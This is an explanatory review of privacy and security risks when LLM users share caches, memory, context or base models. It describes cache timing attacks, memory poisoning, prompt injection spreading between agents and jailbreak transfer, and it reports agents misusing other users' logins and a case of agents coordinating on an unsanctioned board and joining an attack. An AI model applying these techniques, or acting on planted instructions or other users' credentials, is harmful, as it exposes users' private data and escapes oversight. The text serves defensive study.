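Gateways, which pass many customers' requests on to model providers, have brought the sharing back. OpenRouter, a large gateway, uses its own accounts with the providers by default, so a provider treats all those customers as one organisation. Fahey found that one OpenRouter customer could get cache hits on another's text at all three providers. At Groq this happened in every test that reported cached tokens, and at OpenAI in 4.8% of them. The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

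Sun and colleagues used a test with four requests. Alice's account sends a long random text, Bob's sends the same text, Alice's repeats it, and Bob's sends something unrelated. If only the second and third replies report cached tokens, Bob's request has read a cache entry that Alice's created. Of 28 heavily used models on OpenRouter, 12 gave this result on at least one route and one tested negative. The other 15 had inconclusive results or were not tested. The study used only one pair of accounts, so it does not show how common the leak is across all traffic.

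By default, none of the five open-source gateway programs examined assigned each customer a separate provider account, and all five let one customer read another's cache entries at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An operator cannot always fix this by opening more accounts. Anthropic allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces, so a gateway with more customers than that has to put some of them in the same workspace.

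### What an attacker can recover

An attacker who gets a cache hit learns that someone using the same cache recently sent a certain text, but not who sent it. Researchers have published three attacks designed to reveal more, EarlyBird, PromptPeek and InputSnatch. Their success rates measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The figures below come from Addagada and from Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*.

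| Attack | What the attacker tries to do | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | Reconstruct an unknown prompt one token at a time | 89% on average |
| PromptPeek | Reconstruct a user's input, the template around it, or the whole prompt | 99%, 98% and 95% |
| InputSnatch, on prefix caches | Fill in the blanks of a known template | 62% for diseases, 13.5% for descriptions of symptoms |
| InputSnatch, on caches that match by meaning | Find stored questions without knowing their wording | 43% to 100% across 13 areas of law |

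Addagada describes PromptPeek as identifying which of a list of known prompts the victim used. Chu and colleagues report that it needs 148 to 306 requests per token, which fits reconstructing the prompt better, and Sun and colleagues also class it as reconstruction.

EarlyBird depends on a cache that stores tokens one by one, so each correct guess produces a slightly longer match. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the attacker needs at most 152,000 guesses for the next token, or about 2.4 million for the next 16. vLLM no longer allows single-token blocks. With 16-token blocks, the attacker sees nothing until all 16 tokens are right, and there are 152,000¹⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁸³.

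Gu and colleagues doubted that EarlyBird was a practical threat. Its inventors ran it on a local machine without network delays, knew what kind of prompts to expect and cleared the cache between measurements. An attacker using a real service can't clear the cache. Their first probe stores the text they are testing, so a second probe with the same text gets a hit whether or not anyone else ever sent it. When Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts from commercial services, they could not reliably detect one additional cached token.

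Confirming a guess is far easier. Suppose a bank's assistant turns every request into "Show transactions for account <number> in <month>", after a long set of fixed instructions. An attacker who knows the template can fill in one account number and the right month, send the whole text and see whether it gets a cache hit. This takes one query because the attacker supplies the complete block instead of reconstructing it. If the month is unknown and falls in the same block, it takes up to 12 queries. The attacker could also try a list of account numbers to find out which customers the bank had recently served.

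Providers often cache only prompts above a minimum length, such as 1,024 tokens, but this offers little protection against an attacker who can copy the fixed instructions. Sun and colleagues collected 17 sets of public instructions from coding agents, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens.

They also tested extraction on a working gateway that reported the exact number of cached tokens. A second account of their own sent a secret of eight words, each chosen from four known possibilities, and the attack recovered all eight. This took 258 requests, including the controls needed to separate the victim's cache entries from the attacker's. They estimate that the same method would take 98,370 requests if each word came from a list of 2,048. They found no working service on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text. For now, the realistic danger is that a stranger confirms a good guess about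 what a prompt contains, which is serious if the guess is that a particular patient has a particular disease.

### Giving each customer its own cache entries

Cache salting, which keeps each customer's entries separate, removes the hit even when the guess is correct. The server includes a secret value for each tenant, the salt, in the first hash:

h₀ = H(salt, block 0).

Every later hash includes the one before it, so the salt changes them all. Addagada measured the extra computation at about a millionth of a second per request. vLLM already accepts a salt with each request.

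The larger cost is repeated prefill. If a thousand customers use the same coding agent, the server has to process its instructions separately for each of them. Addagada therefore proposes adding the salt only where prompts diverge. If the first k blocks are the same for everyone, they keep their ordinary hashes, and the salt enters at the next block:

hₖ = H(salt, hₖ₋₁, block k).

If a prompt has 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, a salt at the start forces a customer's first request to process all 133 blocks. Moving the salt to the point of divergence reduces that to the last eight, for which Addagada estimates a time to first token of 41.2 ms. The time is 149.6 ms with a cold cache and 32.8 ms with full sharing, so this placement achieves 93% of the saving from full sharing (108.4 of 116.8 ms). If only 1,500 tokens are shared, it achieves 63%.

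Addagada extrapolated these savings from the earlier measurements. Current serving programs do not let an operator choose where the salt starts, so nobody has timed the scheme in use. The security test was a simulation in which every hit took 5 ms and every miss 50 ms. Salting reduced the success of all three attacks from 100% to 0%, but Addagada says both numbers follow from how the simulation was built. The argument about hashes is much better evidence, provided the server applies the right salt to every request.

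Someone also has to decide which text is safe to leave unsalted. Addagada argues that salting the shared part would protect nothing, because everyone's prompts match it. This is true of public instructions, but if the shared part is one company's confidential instructions, a competitor with a leaked copy could check whether the company is using them. Sun and colleagues would share only text that the operator has registered as public. They replayed 5,713 chat requests, each preceded by public agent instructions, and calculated that this rule would cost 1.7 to 2.5% more than unrestricted sharing. Complete separation would cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as unrestricted sharing.

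Keeping customers' caches separate is harder for a gateway, because its customers need separate salts on the provider's server. None of the providers Sun and colleagues measured lets an API customer set a salt that the provider guarantees to enforce. OpenAI accepts a value that influences where it looks for cached text. In a small test, giving each gateway customer a different value stopped the cross-customer cache hits, but OpenAI offers the setting for routing requests and makes no promise about security.

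### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores finished answers instead of keys and values. It converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. If a new question is close enough to a stored one, the application returns the stored answer without running the model. Someone who asks "How do I cancel my policy?" may get the answer written for "How can I end my insurance?"

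Salting fails here because a semantic cache searches for the nearest stored question rather than an equal hash. A salt changes the whole hash, but it doesn't make two similar questions less similar. The operator has to keep a separate index for each customer and search only that customer's index. Addagada recommends this but did not test it.

A semantic cache shared between customers is also easier to probe, since the attacker only has to ask about roughly the right subject. It may even leak content directly. If the stored answer mentions the first customer's renewal date, a second customer who receives that answer sees the date without measuring anything.

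### Sharing only what looks harmless

How much reuse a provider loses by separating customers depends on the prompts those customers send. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small because unrelated customers rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text. Chu and colleagues measured reuse in three collections of prompts and found that it varied widely among them.

| Collection | Reuse within one user's prompts | Reuse between users |
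|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT V3 | 7% | 25% |
| Multiturn Chat | 31% | 9% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63% |

In experiments, separate caches increased the time to first token by 2 to 9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8 to 39% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

SafeKV, an alternative to separate caches, treats every new cache block as private and checks it in the background. Fixed rules check for obvious patterns such as email addresses, then a small language model checks for less obvious personal details. If the small model gives an uncertain result, the main model classifies the block using the recent conversation. Blocks that pass become available to everyone, but the system makes them private again if it detects suspicious access. SafeKV processed up to 2.66 times as many requests in a given time as separate caches did. On average, attackers failed to tell cache hits from misses on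 sensitive text in more than 94% of attempts.

That leaves up to 6% in which they may have succeeded, whereas a correctly applied salt leaves none. The checks are weakest when sensitivity depends on context. On longer prompts of this kind, the small model's accuracy fell to about 50%, although the strongest main model stayed above 90%. The system also looks mainly for personal data, so it might well approve a paragraph that describes a planned takeover without naming anyone.

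*Mirage* (2026) objects that selective sharing still makes everyone who uses a prefix marked as sensitive wait for the server to process it again. *CachePrune* (2026) proposes sharing all but the sensitive tokens, which avoids more of this reprocessing but relies just as much on identifying sensitive text correctly.

### Where the saved time goes

A provider could also share the whole cache and delay the reply to each cache hit until it takes as long as a miss. Customers would get no faster replies, but the provider would still save processor time. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) showed that this delay does not fully hide the hit, because the requests behind it in the queue are still served sooner.

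Serving programs work in steps and process requests in batches (see the discussion of costs). Each step has room for a fixed number of tokens, typically 2,048 on the server that Sun and Xiao used. The program fills each step with requests in order of arrival, and a request that doesn't fit continues in the next step. Text from different requests does not mix within a batch, but a request that hits the cache takes up less room, so the requests behind it move forward.

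The simplest version of the attack uses four requests. The first has 4,096 tokens and fills two steps. The second, the probe, contains the text the attacker wants to check (say, 1,024 tokens) plus 100 new tokens. The third, a "listener", has 1,948 new tokens unrelated to the text. The fourth keeps the queue full.

| | Text in the cache | Text not in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the probe needs | 100 | 1,124 |
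| Room left in the third step | 1,948 | 924 |
| Listener finishes in | Third step | Fourth step |

In the experiment, the listener's reply came about 153 ms after the first request's reply if the text was cached, and more than 300 ms after it if not. The provider can't change this by delaying the reply to the probe, however long the delay.

Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's advantage, the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of giving that answer when it isn't. An attacker who is always right has an advantage of 1, and one who guesses has an advantage of 0. On an otherwise idle server, the advantage was at least 0.985. On a busy server, the attacker has to send more listeners, up to 176 requests for a 256-token text. With recorded customer traffic at up to half the server's capacity, one probe still achieved an advantage of at least 0.98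 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

Another test used a program that answered questions by first retrieving passages from 48 Wikipedia articles. Given four candidate passages and the time of the victim's question, the attacker identified the one the program had retrieved first in 85 to 97% of cases.

The researchers did all of this on their own servers, and a commercial service would be harder to attack. The attacker has to send a burst of requests in less than a tenth of a second, ideally without any other customer's request arriving in between. When four servers took turns receiving requests, a single probe for a 1,024-token text had an advantage of at most 0.11. False alarms are also a problem when the attacker searches a long list of candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, Sun and Xiao can guarantee only a 14% chance that a positive answer is right.

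Other defences did little better than delaying cache hits. Random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time a cache hit saves before the attacker's advantage fell to 0.1. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) proposed a form of selective isolation that marks which account owns each block. Sun and Xiao found that they could read these marks through a side channel with an advantage of at least 0.97.

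Under noninterference, customers can't tell whether other people's text is in the cache, so they can't get faster replies because of it. Sun and Xiao prove this, and also show that if some leakage is acceptable, the benefit a customer can get from other accounts' text is limited in proportion to the leakage. A provider that wants no leakage can keep the savings for itself by holding each reply until it would have been ready without any cache hits between customers. Sun and Xiao show that this is possible in principle on a single server, but the provider would have to add safety margins because it knows only approximately how much processing time the hits saved. They recommend salting instead.

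Salting stops the attack, but customers still share a queue and may be able to infer from their own delays how busy the others are. This leak is minor for most customers, and a private server would be an expensive way to prevent it.

### The ChatGPT incident of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some people could see the titles of other users' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced this well-known leak to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user data from a shared cache. The leak involved no attacker or timing measurements, and the cache was an ordinary database cache that did not hold the model's keys and values.

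The servers reused a pool of connections to the cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply could remain in the connection. The next request on that connection might receive the earlier reply, even if the two requests came from different users. OpenAI said the same bug may have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

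Salting would not have prevented this, because the server requested the right entry but received the reply to another user's request. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

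## Whether users and agents can safely share memory and context

OpenAI now checks that a cached record belongs to the user who requested it. This works well when every record has one owner, but many companies want an AI agent to keep records for a whole team, so that what it works out for one employee helps the next. Unlike a prompt cache, which can only make replies faster, this shared memory changes their content.

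### How one user's text reaches another

Most memory stores work by search. When an agent finishes a task, the software around the model saves a record, which might include the question, some background facts and the code that produced the answer. When a later request comes in, the software finds the few records closest to it in meaning and copies them into the model's context as worked examples. A shared conversation needs no search, because the software puts everyone's earlier messages into the context each time. A shared file's text enters the context when a user asks the agent to read it.

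An operating system stores a file's owner and permissions outside the file, where nothing in the text can change them. A model's context has no such separation. The standing instructions, the current request, a colleague's old note and a downloaded report all become one sequence of tokens. A developer can put "note from Alice" in front of a note, but that label is also text, and anyone who can write a note can forge one. Developers train models to give some parts of the context more weight than others, which often works. But the training doesn't guarantee that a model will treat Alice's note as Alice's, or a sentence in a report as information instead of an instruction.

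### Contamination without an attacker

Suppose hospital staff ask one agent questions about patient records. One user asks for the number of patients last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and saves the exchange. Another user then asks the same question but means the calendar year, for which the right answer is 0. The agent applies the first user's definition and answers 2.

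Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this unintentional cross-user contamination in *No Attacker Needed*. To measure it, they wrote 34 conventions like the one about "last year", each sensible for the user who introduced it. They paired each with up to three related tasks for another user, and kept only tasks the agent completed correctly without the convention. They ran each task with and without the first user's exchange in the shared state, three times per pair, and counted the runs in which the exchange changed the output. All the agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

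Two of the three test sets, MIMIC-III and eICU, contain hospital records. An agent called EHRAgent searches them by writing code and saves its questions and code in a shared memory store. The third simulates a company's Slack workspace, where the agent sees everyone's earlier messages.

The conventions caused three types of contamination. Semantic contamination changes what a term such as "last year" means. Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes results, for example by rounding costs to whole numbers. Procedural contamination changes the steps the agent follows, such as counting each patient once when the later user wants every occurrence counted.

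The researchers also tested a defence in which a model rewrites each exchange to remove personal preferences and local definitions before the agent saves it. The table gives the share of contaminated runs without this cleaning and then with it.

| Test set | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
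| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

These rates show that when a convention conflicts with a later task, the agent applies the wrong user's convention more often than not. The researchers chose conventions that would cause this conflict, so the rates don't measure how often contamination happens in an ordinary office.

Cleaning worked well on Slack because the convention existed only in the conversation. In EHRAgent's records, cleaning removed the sentence asking for rounded costs but left the rounding command in the saved code, which the agent then copied. Yang and colleagues think the agent copied more code on MIMIC-III because that database has 17 tables and new queries are harder to write. Procedural conventions were the hardest to remove from the hospital records because these conventions shape the whole program, including the order it combines tables in.

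A plausible but wrong patient count is hard to notice. On eICU without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures, which is less harmful because the user can see that something has gone wrong.

### Leaks between colleagues

An agent may also apply a colleague's information correctly but show it to the wrong person. To schedule a meeting, it needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PiSAs* with 265 invented workplace scenarios. They labelled each fact by whether the task needs it and who may know it. Every task can be solved correctly without revealing anything improper, and nobody in the scenarios is trying to cause a leak.

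In one arrangement, each user had a separate agent that held only that user's information and asked the other agents for anything else it needed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and no lasting memory, the agents received 14.9 to 28.0% of the facts their users were not supposed to know, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. When the agents had a shared memory store as well as private ones, the range rose to 35.6 to 50.0%. Their messages contained less improper information, mainly because the agents looked things up in the shared store instead of asking each other. Memory also helped them gather 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed.

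The leak rates are somewhat higher than a user would see in a single run, because Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run. They also counted a fact as leaked once it was stored where the wrong person's agent could read it, even if that agent never passed it on.

The models were good at leaving out obviously irrelevant information. When a single agent held all the facts, GPT-5.6 Sol included only 0.2% of unrelated personal facts in the information it gathered for a task. But it included 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact the task needed, such as the reason for an appointment, and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but were not.

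### Content planted for a later user

An attacker can plant harmful records in an agent's memory without direct access to the store if the agent fills that memory from ordinary use. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called MINJA, in which someone who can only send the agent requests gets it to save harmful records, which it may later retrieve for other users. In another attack, the harmful content comes from a web page that the agent reads while working, and the attacker never contacts the agent.

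AgentPoison, an attack that does assume access to the store, succeeded more than 80% of the time when less than 0.1% of the records were harmful. So few are enough because the software retrieves only the records closest to the request. Suppose an attacker has written ten of the 10,000 records in a store, or 0.1%, and all ten closely resemble the victim's question. If the agent reads five records per request, all five could be the attacker's.

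The attacker may have left weeks before the agent retrieves the record, so a filter that checks only the victim's messages will find nothing wrong. Saving a claim can also make it seem more certain. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, agents sometimes recorded a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it.

Some published success rates for such attacks cover only the attempts in which the agent saved the harmful record. If the agent saves it in half of all attempts, and 60% of the saved records change a later answer, the attack as a whole works 30% of the time.

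Deleting a planted record may not undo the damage, because agents develop new procedures from old ones. In a study described by Lin and colleagues, removing the harmful procedures recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Removing everything the agent had derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

### Spread from agent to agent

Agents share a context if a single call to the model decides what all of them do. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested a planner that controls simulated household robots this way. Each call contained every robot's observations, and the model returned one action for each robot. The researchers planted harmful instructions in one robot's observations and checked whether its teammate acted on them.

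With one shared call, the teammate acted on the planted instructions in three of five runs. When the planner made a separate call for each robot, containing only that robot's own observations, the teammate did so in none of five. With so few runs, the second result is consistent with a true rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. The rate with one shared call is also uncertain, since the teammate acted on the instructions in all five runs of an earlier test with the same set-up. A better reason to expect separate calls to help is that they keep the planted text out of the observations in the teammate's call.

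In the shared call, instructions planted with the first robot affected the robots listed after it, but instructions planted with the last robot never affected the robots listed before it. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that the model had already chosen the earlier robots' actions by the time it reached the planted text. This is probably wrong, because a model processes the whole prompt before it produces any output.

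With separate calls, the robots still shared a task list and a memory. In a later test with more carefully written instructions, the planted content entered the shared memory in all five runs, and the teammate acted on it in one. Separate calls also did not protect the robot that received the instructions directly.

Agents can pass harmful text to each other through files even if their memories are private. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal assistants that belong to different users and cannot send each other messages. One assistant reads a document with hidden instructions, saves them in its memory, and later includes them in a new document for its user. When another user's assistant reads the new document, the process repeats. In the larger simulations, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the instructions reached 60 to 80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight steps.

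The main version of the attack also needed the assistants to contact a server the attacker controlled, so an operator could stop it by blocking such connections. Without the server, the instructions degrade at each step because assistants summarise and paraphrase what they read. The researchers tuned the instructions separately for each model, so spreading them among assistants that run different models may be harder.

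Agents that are supposed to be isolated may also find a shared place to write that nobody intended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board during the Hugging Face incident, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

### What users gain from each other's experience

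Keeping every user's memory separate would prevent much of this harm, but each agent would have to learn the same things again. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of sharing in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Their system, ShareMem, shares procedures but keeps preferences private. A shared entry might contain steps for writing a certain kind of program, including an instruction to look up the user's naming rules. The agent then searches that user's preferences, and the software prevents it from searching anyone else's.

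Using four models, Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with agents that used only their own user's records. In web navigation, ShareMem raised the share of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points. It raised average success by 1.25 to 2.46 points on personal tasks such as deliveries and travel, and coding scores by 0.16 to 2.91 points out of 100.

The web test favoured sharing because the researchers arranged the data so that no user had earlier experience with the websites in their tasks. When users' own records covered the right website for about half of the tasks, the gain from sharing fell from 4.10 to 1.30 points. The gain disappeared when the records covered the right website for nearly all tasks. Sharing is therefore most useful to new users or those with an unfamiliar task.

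A version of the system that also retrieved other users' preferences, labeled by source, scored lower on average than ShareMem for every model in both tests that involved preferences. When the researchers examined its failures, they found agents following other users' preferences despite the labels and explicit instructions not to.

These gains are modest but real, and they come from ordinary use, so they do not show how ShareMem would withstand an attack. A harmful procedure in the shared pool could reach every user. ShareMem also relies on a model to remove personal details from procedures before sharing them, and a similar cleaning step left users' conventions in EHRAgent's code.

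### How the defences compare

To see where a defence acts, it helps to divide the harm into stages, as So, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Whose Credential Is It?* for login details. An agent is *exposed* when another user's login reaches its context. It may then *use* the login, and it may *change* something in the other user's account. In their simulation, an agent can use another user's login only after exposure, and can change the account only by using the login, so

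P(change) = P(exposure) × P(use | exposure) × P(change | use).

So and colleagues put the logins of 99 simulated users into one store. Searches of the store returned somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. Yet a DeepSeek model used another person's login in only 0 to 3 of 60 tasks, depending on how the notes described the login. The exposure rate therefore greatly overstates how often logins are misused. It is a better measure of harm for medical details, because a colleague who reads one has already learned something private.

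The risk was much higher when the memory lacked the user's own login for an app and presented someone else's as the user's record. In this stress test, each of seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. The DeepSeek model was always exposed to the other person's login, used it in 31 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in 10 of those, or 29% of all runs. That figure excludes runs in which the agent only read the other person's email. When the memory also included the user's own login, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1.

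Giving each user a separate store reduces exposure through memory to zero, whatever the model does with the text it reads, but leaves each agent with less information. In *PiSAs*, a single agent with access to everything gathered 91 to 99% of the facts a task needed, depending on the model, while separate agents that messaged each other directly gathered only 45 to 69%. The separate agents still leaked 10 to 34% of the facts they were supposed to keep from someone, because a partition does not control what agents send each other.

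The ownership check described earlier for memory stores has to use the logged-in user's identity, both when the agent saves a record and when it retrieves one. When So and colleagues had a model guess the owners of unlabelled notes, it identified 69% of them, but none when the usernames were phone numbers.

Summaries need a stricter rule, which is that only people who may read every source note should see the summary. If Alice and Bob may read one note, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob should see a summary that combines them. As an agent merges more notes, fewer people can safely read the result. An ownership check also doesn't establish whether a record applies to the person reading it. Even if both users in the hospital example had permission to see each other's questions, the second would still get the wrong number.

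A provenance label shows where a record came from. Placing the label in the context can make the model less likely to use the record, but does not prevent the record's exposure. The next table combines the stress-test results for all seven models.

| How the memory presented another user's login | Runs in which an agent used it, out of 245 | Range across models, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Record with no owner | 209 | 28–33 |
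| Same record with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 116 | 0–28 |
| Tagged record with a warning that some sessions were for other users | 47 | 0–23 |
| Sentence about an earlier session, with no owner | 60 | 0–20 |
| Same sentence with the owner's name in it | 1 | 0–1 |

Naming each login's owner in the record reduced misuse far more than adding a general rule. Telling the models to use only the requester's own logins reduced misuse of unlabelled records from 31 runs to 13 for the DeepSeek model, but only from 31 to 25 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Labelling had a small drawback, since each model completed three to five fewer tasks with labelled records when its memory contained only correct logins.

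But when a label in the memory wrongly named the requester as the owner, agents used the other person's login in 13 to 32 of 35 runs. The software should take the owner's name from the login system, never from the text of a note. Labels may work better for passwords than for advice, because a password plainly belongs to one account, while another user's preference can look like a good suggestion. That may be why labels did not prevent the errors in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

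Provenance also helps with repairs. If each record lists the records it came from, an operator can delete a planted procedure together with everything the agent derived from it. But *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works and found more emphasis on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on controlling, correcting or deleting it.

The remaining option is to give the model all the information and rely on its judgement about what to disclose. *PiSAs* tested eight models, all instructed to put privacy first. Even when each user had a separate agent, 80 to 100% of runs either leaked something or missed a fact that the task needed. Adding a separate filter to a single agent's output cut improper disclosures from 24.8% to about 6%, but even the better of the two filters reduced the share of needed facts included from 97.0% to 77.9%.

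Some of these decisions are hard for people too. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels about who may know a fact 80.6% of the time. A company can settle the common cases in advance by writing rules for who may see what and enforcing them in code. It would still need a model or a person to judge whether a colleague's way of doing something suits the task.

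## Whether a base model's weaknesses reach the applications built on it

Customers can have separate memory stores and still share the same model. If the model's weights have a flaw, every application that uses them may have it too. How likely that is depends on how the developers built their applications.

In one arrangement, many applications send requests to the same hosted model. They all use the same weights, so there is little doubt that they inherit the model's weaknesses. A jailbreak that works on a homework tutor will also work on a bank's assistant unless something the bank has added, such as a filter, stops it.

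Some developers release a base model, and companies fine-tune their own copies. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a jailbreak that works on the base model may fail on a copy. But an attacker can download the base model and practise attacks on it without being noticed.

### Attacks prepared on the base model

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) studied an attacker who has the base model's weights but not those of the fine-tuned models. Such an attacker usually knows which base model to download. Some companies name it to gain credibility, and the paper cites methods that can identify it with over 90% accuracy by querying the fine-tuned model.

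The researchers fine-tuned each base five times: twice on general instructions, twice on programming tasks and once on mathematics problems. All the bases had already had safety training. The researchers then prepared jailbreaks on a base and tried them on the fine-tuned models. Their main measure is the transfer success rate (TSR), the share of prompts that break both models. For N prompts,

TSR = (1/N) Σ bᵢfᵢ,

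where bᵢ is 1 if prompt i gets a harmful answer from the base and 0 if not, and fᵢ is the same for the fine-tuned model. If 40 of 100 prompts break the base and 30 of those 40 also break the fine-tuned model, the TSR is 30%. A prompt that breaks only the fine-tuned model does not count.

The first version of the paper reported a large difference between a model's own base and other bases. The table shows the average TSR against the five models fine-tuned from Llama2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta.

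| Model used to prepare the attack | Average TSR |
|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, their own base | 60.4% |
| Llama2-13b | 2.4% |
| Llama3-8b | 1.2% |
| Qwen-7b | 0.8% |
| Gemma-7b | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-7b | 0% |

A revised version, with eight bases and a changed attack, found a much smaller difference. Attacks still usually worked best when prepared on the target model's own base, with average TSRs from 62.6% to 89.0%, but many combinations of unrelated models now exceeded 60% too. Prompts prepared on Qwen-7b even worked better on models derived from DeepSeek-7b than on models derived from Qwen-7b. One possible reason is that the revised attack produces fluent text, which may exploit weaknesses that many models share. Having the target's base clearly helps an attacker, but a company can't assume it is safe from attackers who have a different one.

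Fine-tuned versions also do not inherit all of the base model's weaknesses. The revised attack broke Llama2-7b with 87% of its prompts and had an average TSR of 69.6%, so about 80% of the prompts that broke the base model also broke a fine-tuned version. For an older and weaker attack, the share was only 54% (24.4% out of 45%).

Another model classified each answer as harmful or not, which can produce false positives, so two people read 50 of the answers it had counted as successes. They found specific harmful content in 37 and vaguer content in 13, and none was nonsense.

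The pattern held for bases from 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters, although the researchers fine-tuned the largest ones only with LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Further training on human preferences reduced the TSR by 5 to 13 percentage points. Adding a safety reminder to the standing instructions reduced it by 2 to 19 points, depending on the base. The reminder result suggests that applications sharing a hosted model may still fail on the same prompt even if their instructions differ. But the researchers tested reminders on fine-tuned models, and a bank's instructions may restrict its assistant much more than a general reminder does.

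### What the base model's internal states reveal

A base model's internal states give some indication of which prompts that break it will also break its fine-tuned versions. Tan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of its inputs, to predict this from the numbers that each layer of the base model computes for a prompt.

The researchers tested their probes on fine-tuned models not used in training them. Accuracy in predicting transfer generally improved in deeper layers, and in the revised paper it was about 77% at the last layer of Llama2-7b. Some of what determines transfer is therefore present in the base model before a company fine-tunes it.

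It is less clear what the probe detects. It may detect a feature that survives fine-tuning in particular, as Tan and colleagues believe, or it may detect prompts that easily break the base model and would probably break other models too.

### Ancestry or similarity

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides evidence for the second possibility. Angell, Brinkmann and He applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the ten answers and its success as the highest of the ten scores.

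To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose internal representations were closest to it in each model. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|.

Suppose the two models' lists share 60 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt. Together the lists then contain 140 different neighbours, so the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure does not depend directly on how the models refuse dangerous requests.

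The researchers then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They calculated the probability that a prompt that succeeds on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that fails, which would be 50% if strength had no predictive value. This measures how well strength ranks the prompts, not the share of prompts that transfer. Strength predicted success well for all the highly similar pairs of models and for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient for good prediction but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

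Models from one family tend to have similar training data and representations, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of ancestry and similarity. The distillation experiment comes closer to separating them. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. Angell and colleagues did this with three pairs from different families, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The training data contained none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

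In all three pairs, the student became more similar to the teacher. When Gemma-2 27B taught Qwen-2.5 14B, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the average number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 to 59 out of 100. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the teacher, whether they were existing prompts or new ones developed on the student. So two models can share weaknesses without sharing a base model. Keeping a hosted model's weights secret also protects it less than it seems to, because an attacker can train an imitation on its harmless answers and develop jailbreaks on that.

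Similarity probably isn't the whole explanation. It rose early in the distillation and then levelled off, while the success of the jailbreaks followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues suggest the two differed because they measured similarity at only one layer.

The first version of Tan and colleagues' paper suggests that ancestry can matter more for some attacks. Llama2-13b comes from the same developer and generation as Llama2-7b, but attacks prepared on it almost never worked on models derived from Llama2-7b. An attack that depends on fine details of a model's weights may work only on that model's direct descendants, while one that exploits how models generally represent language may also work on other similar models. A proper test would compare how well jailbreaks transfer between related and unrelated pairs of models with the same measured similarity. If they still transferred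 better between the related pairs, ancestry would matter in a way that the similarity measure misses.

### Failures that fine-tuning adds

A fine-tuned model may also fail because fine-tuning has damaged its safety training. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove a model's safeguards, whereas fine-tuning on harmless data alone had a limited effect. Failures caused by the harmful examples originate in fine-tuning, so a perfectly safe base model would not have prevented them.

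Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this effect was not large in their models. The models refused nearly all plainly harmful requests both before and after fine-tuning. That is weak evidence by itself, because a model can keep refusing such requests while becoming easier to trick.

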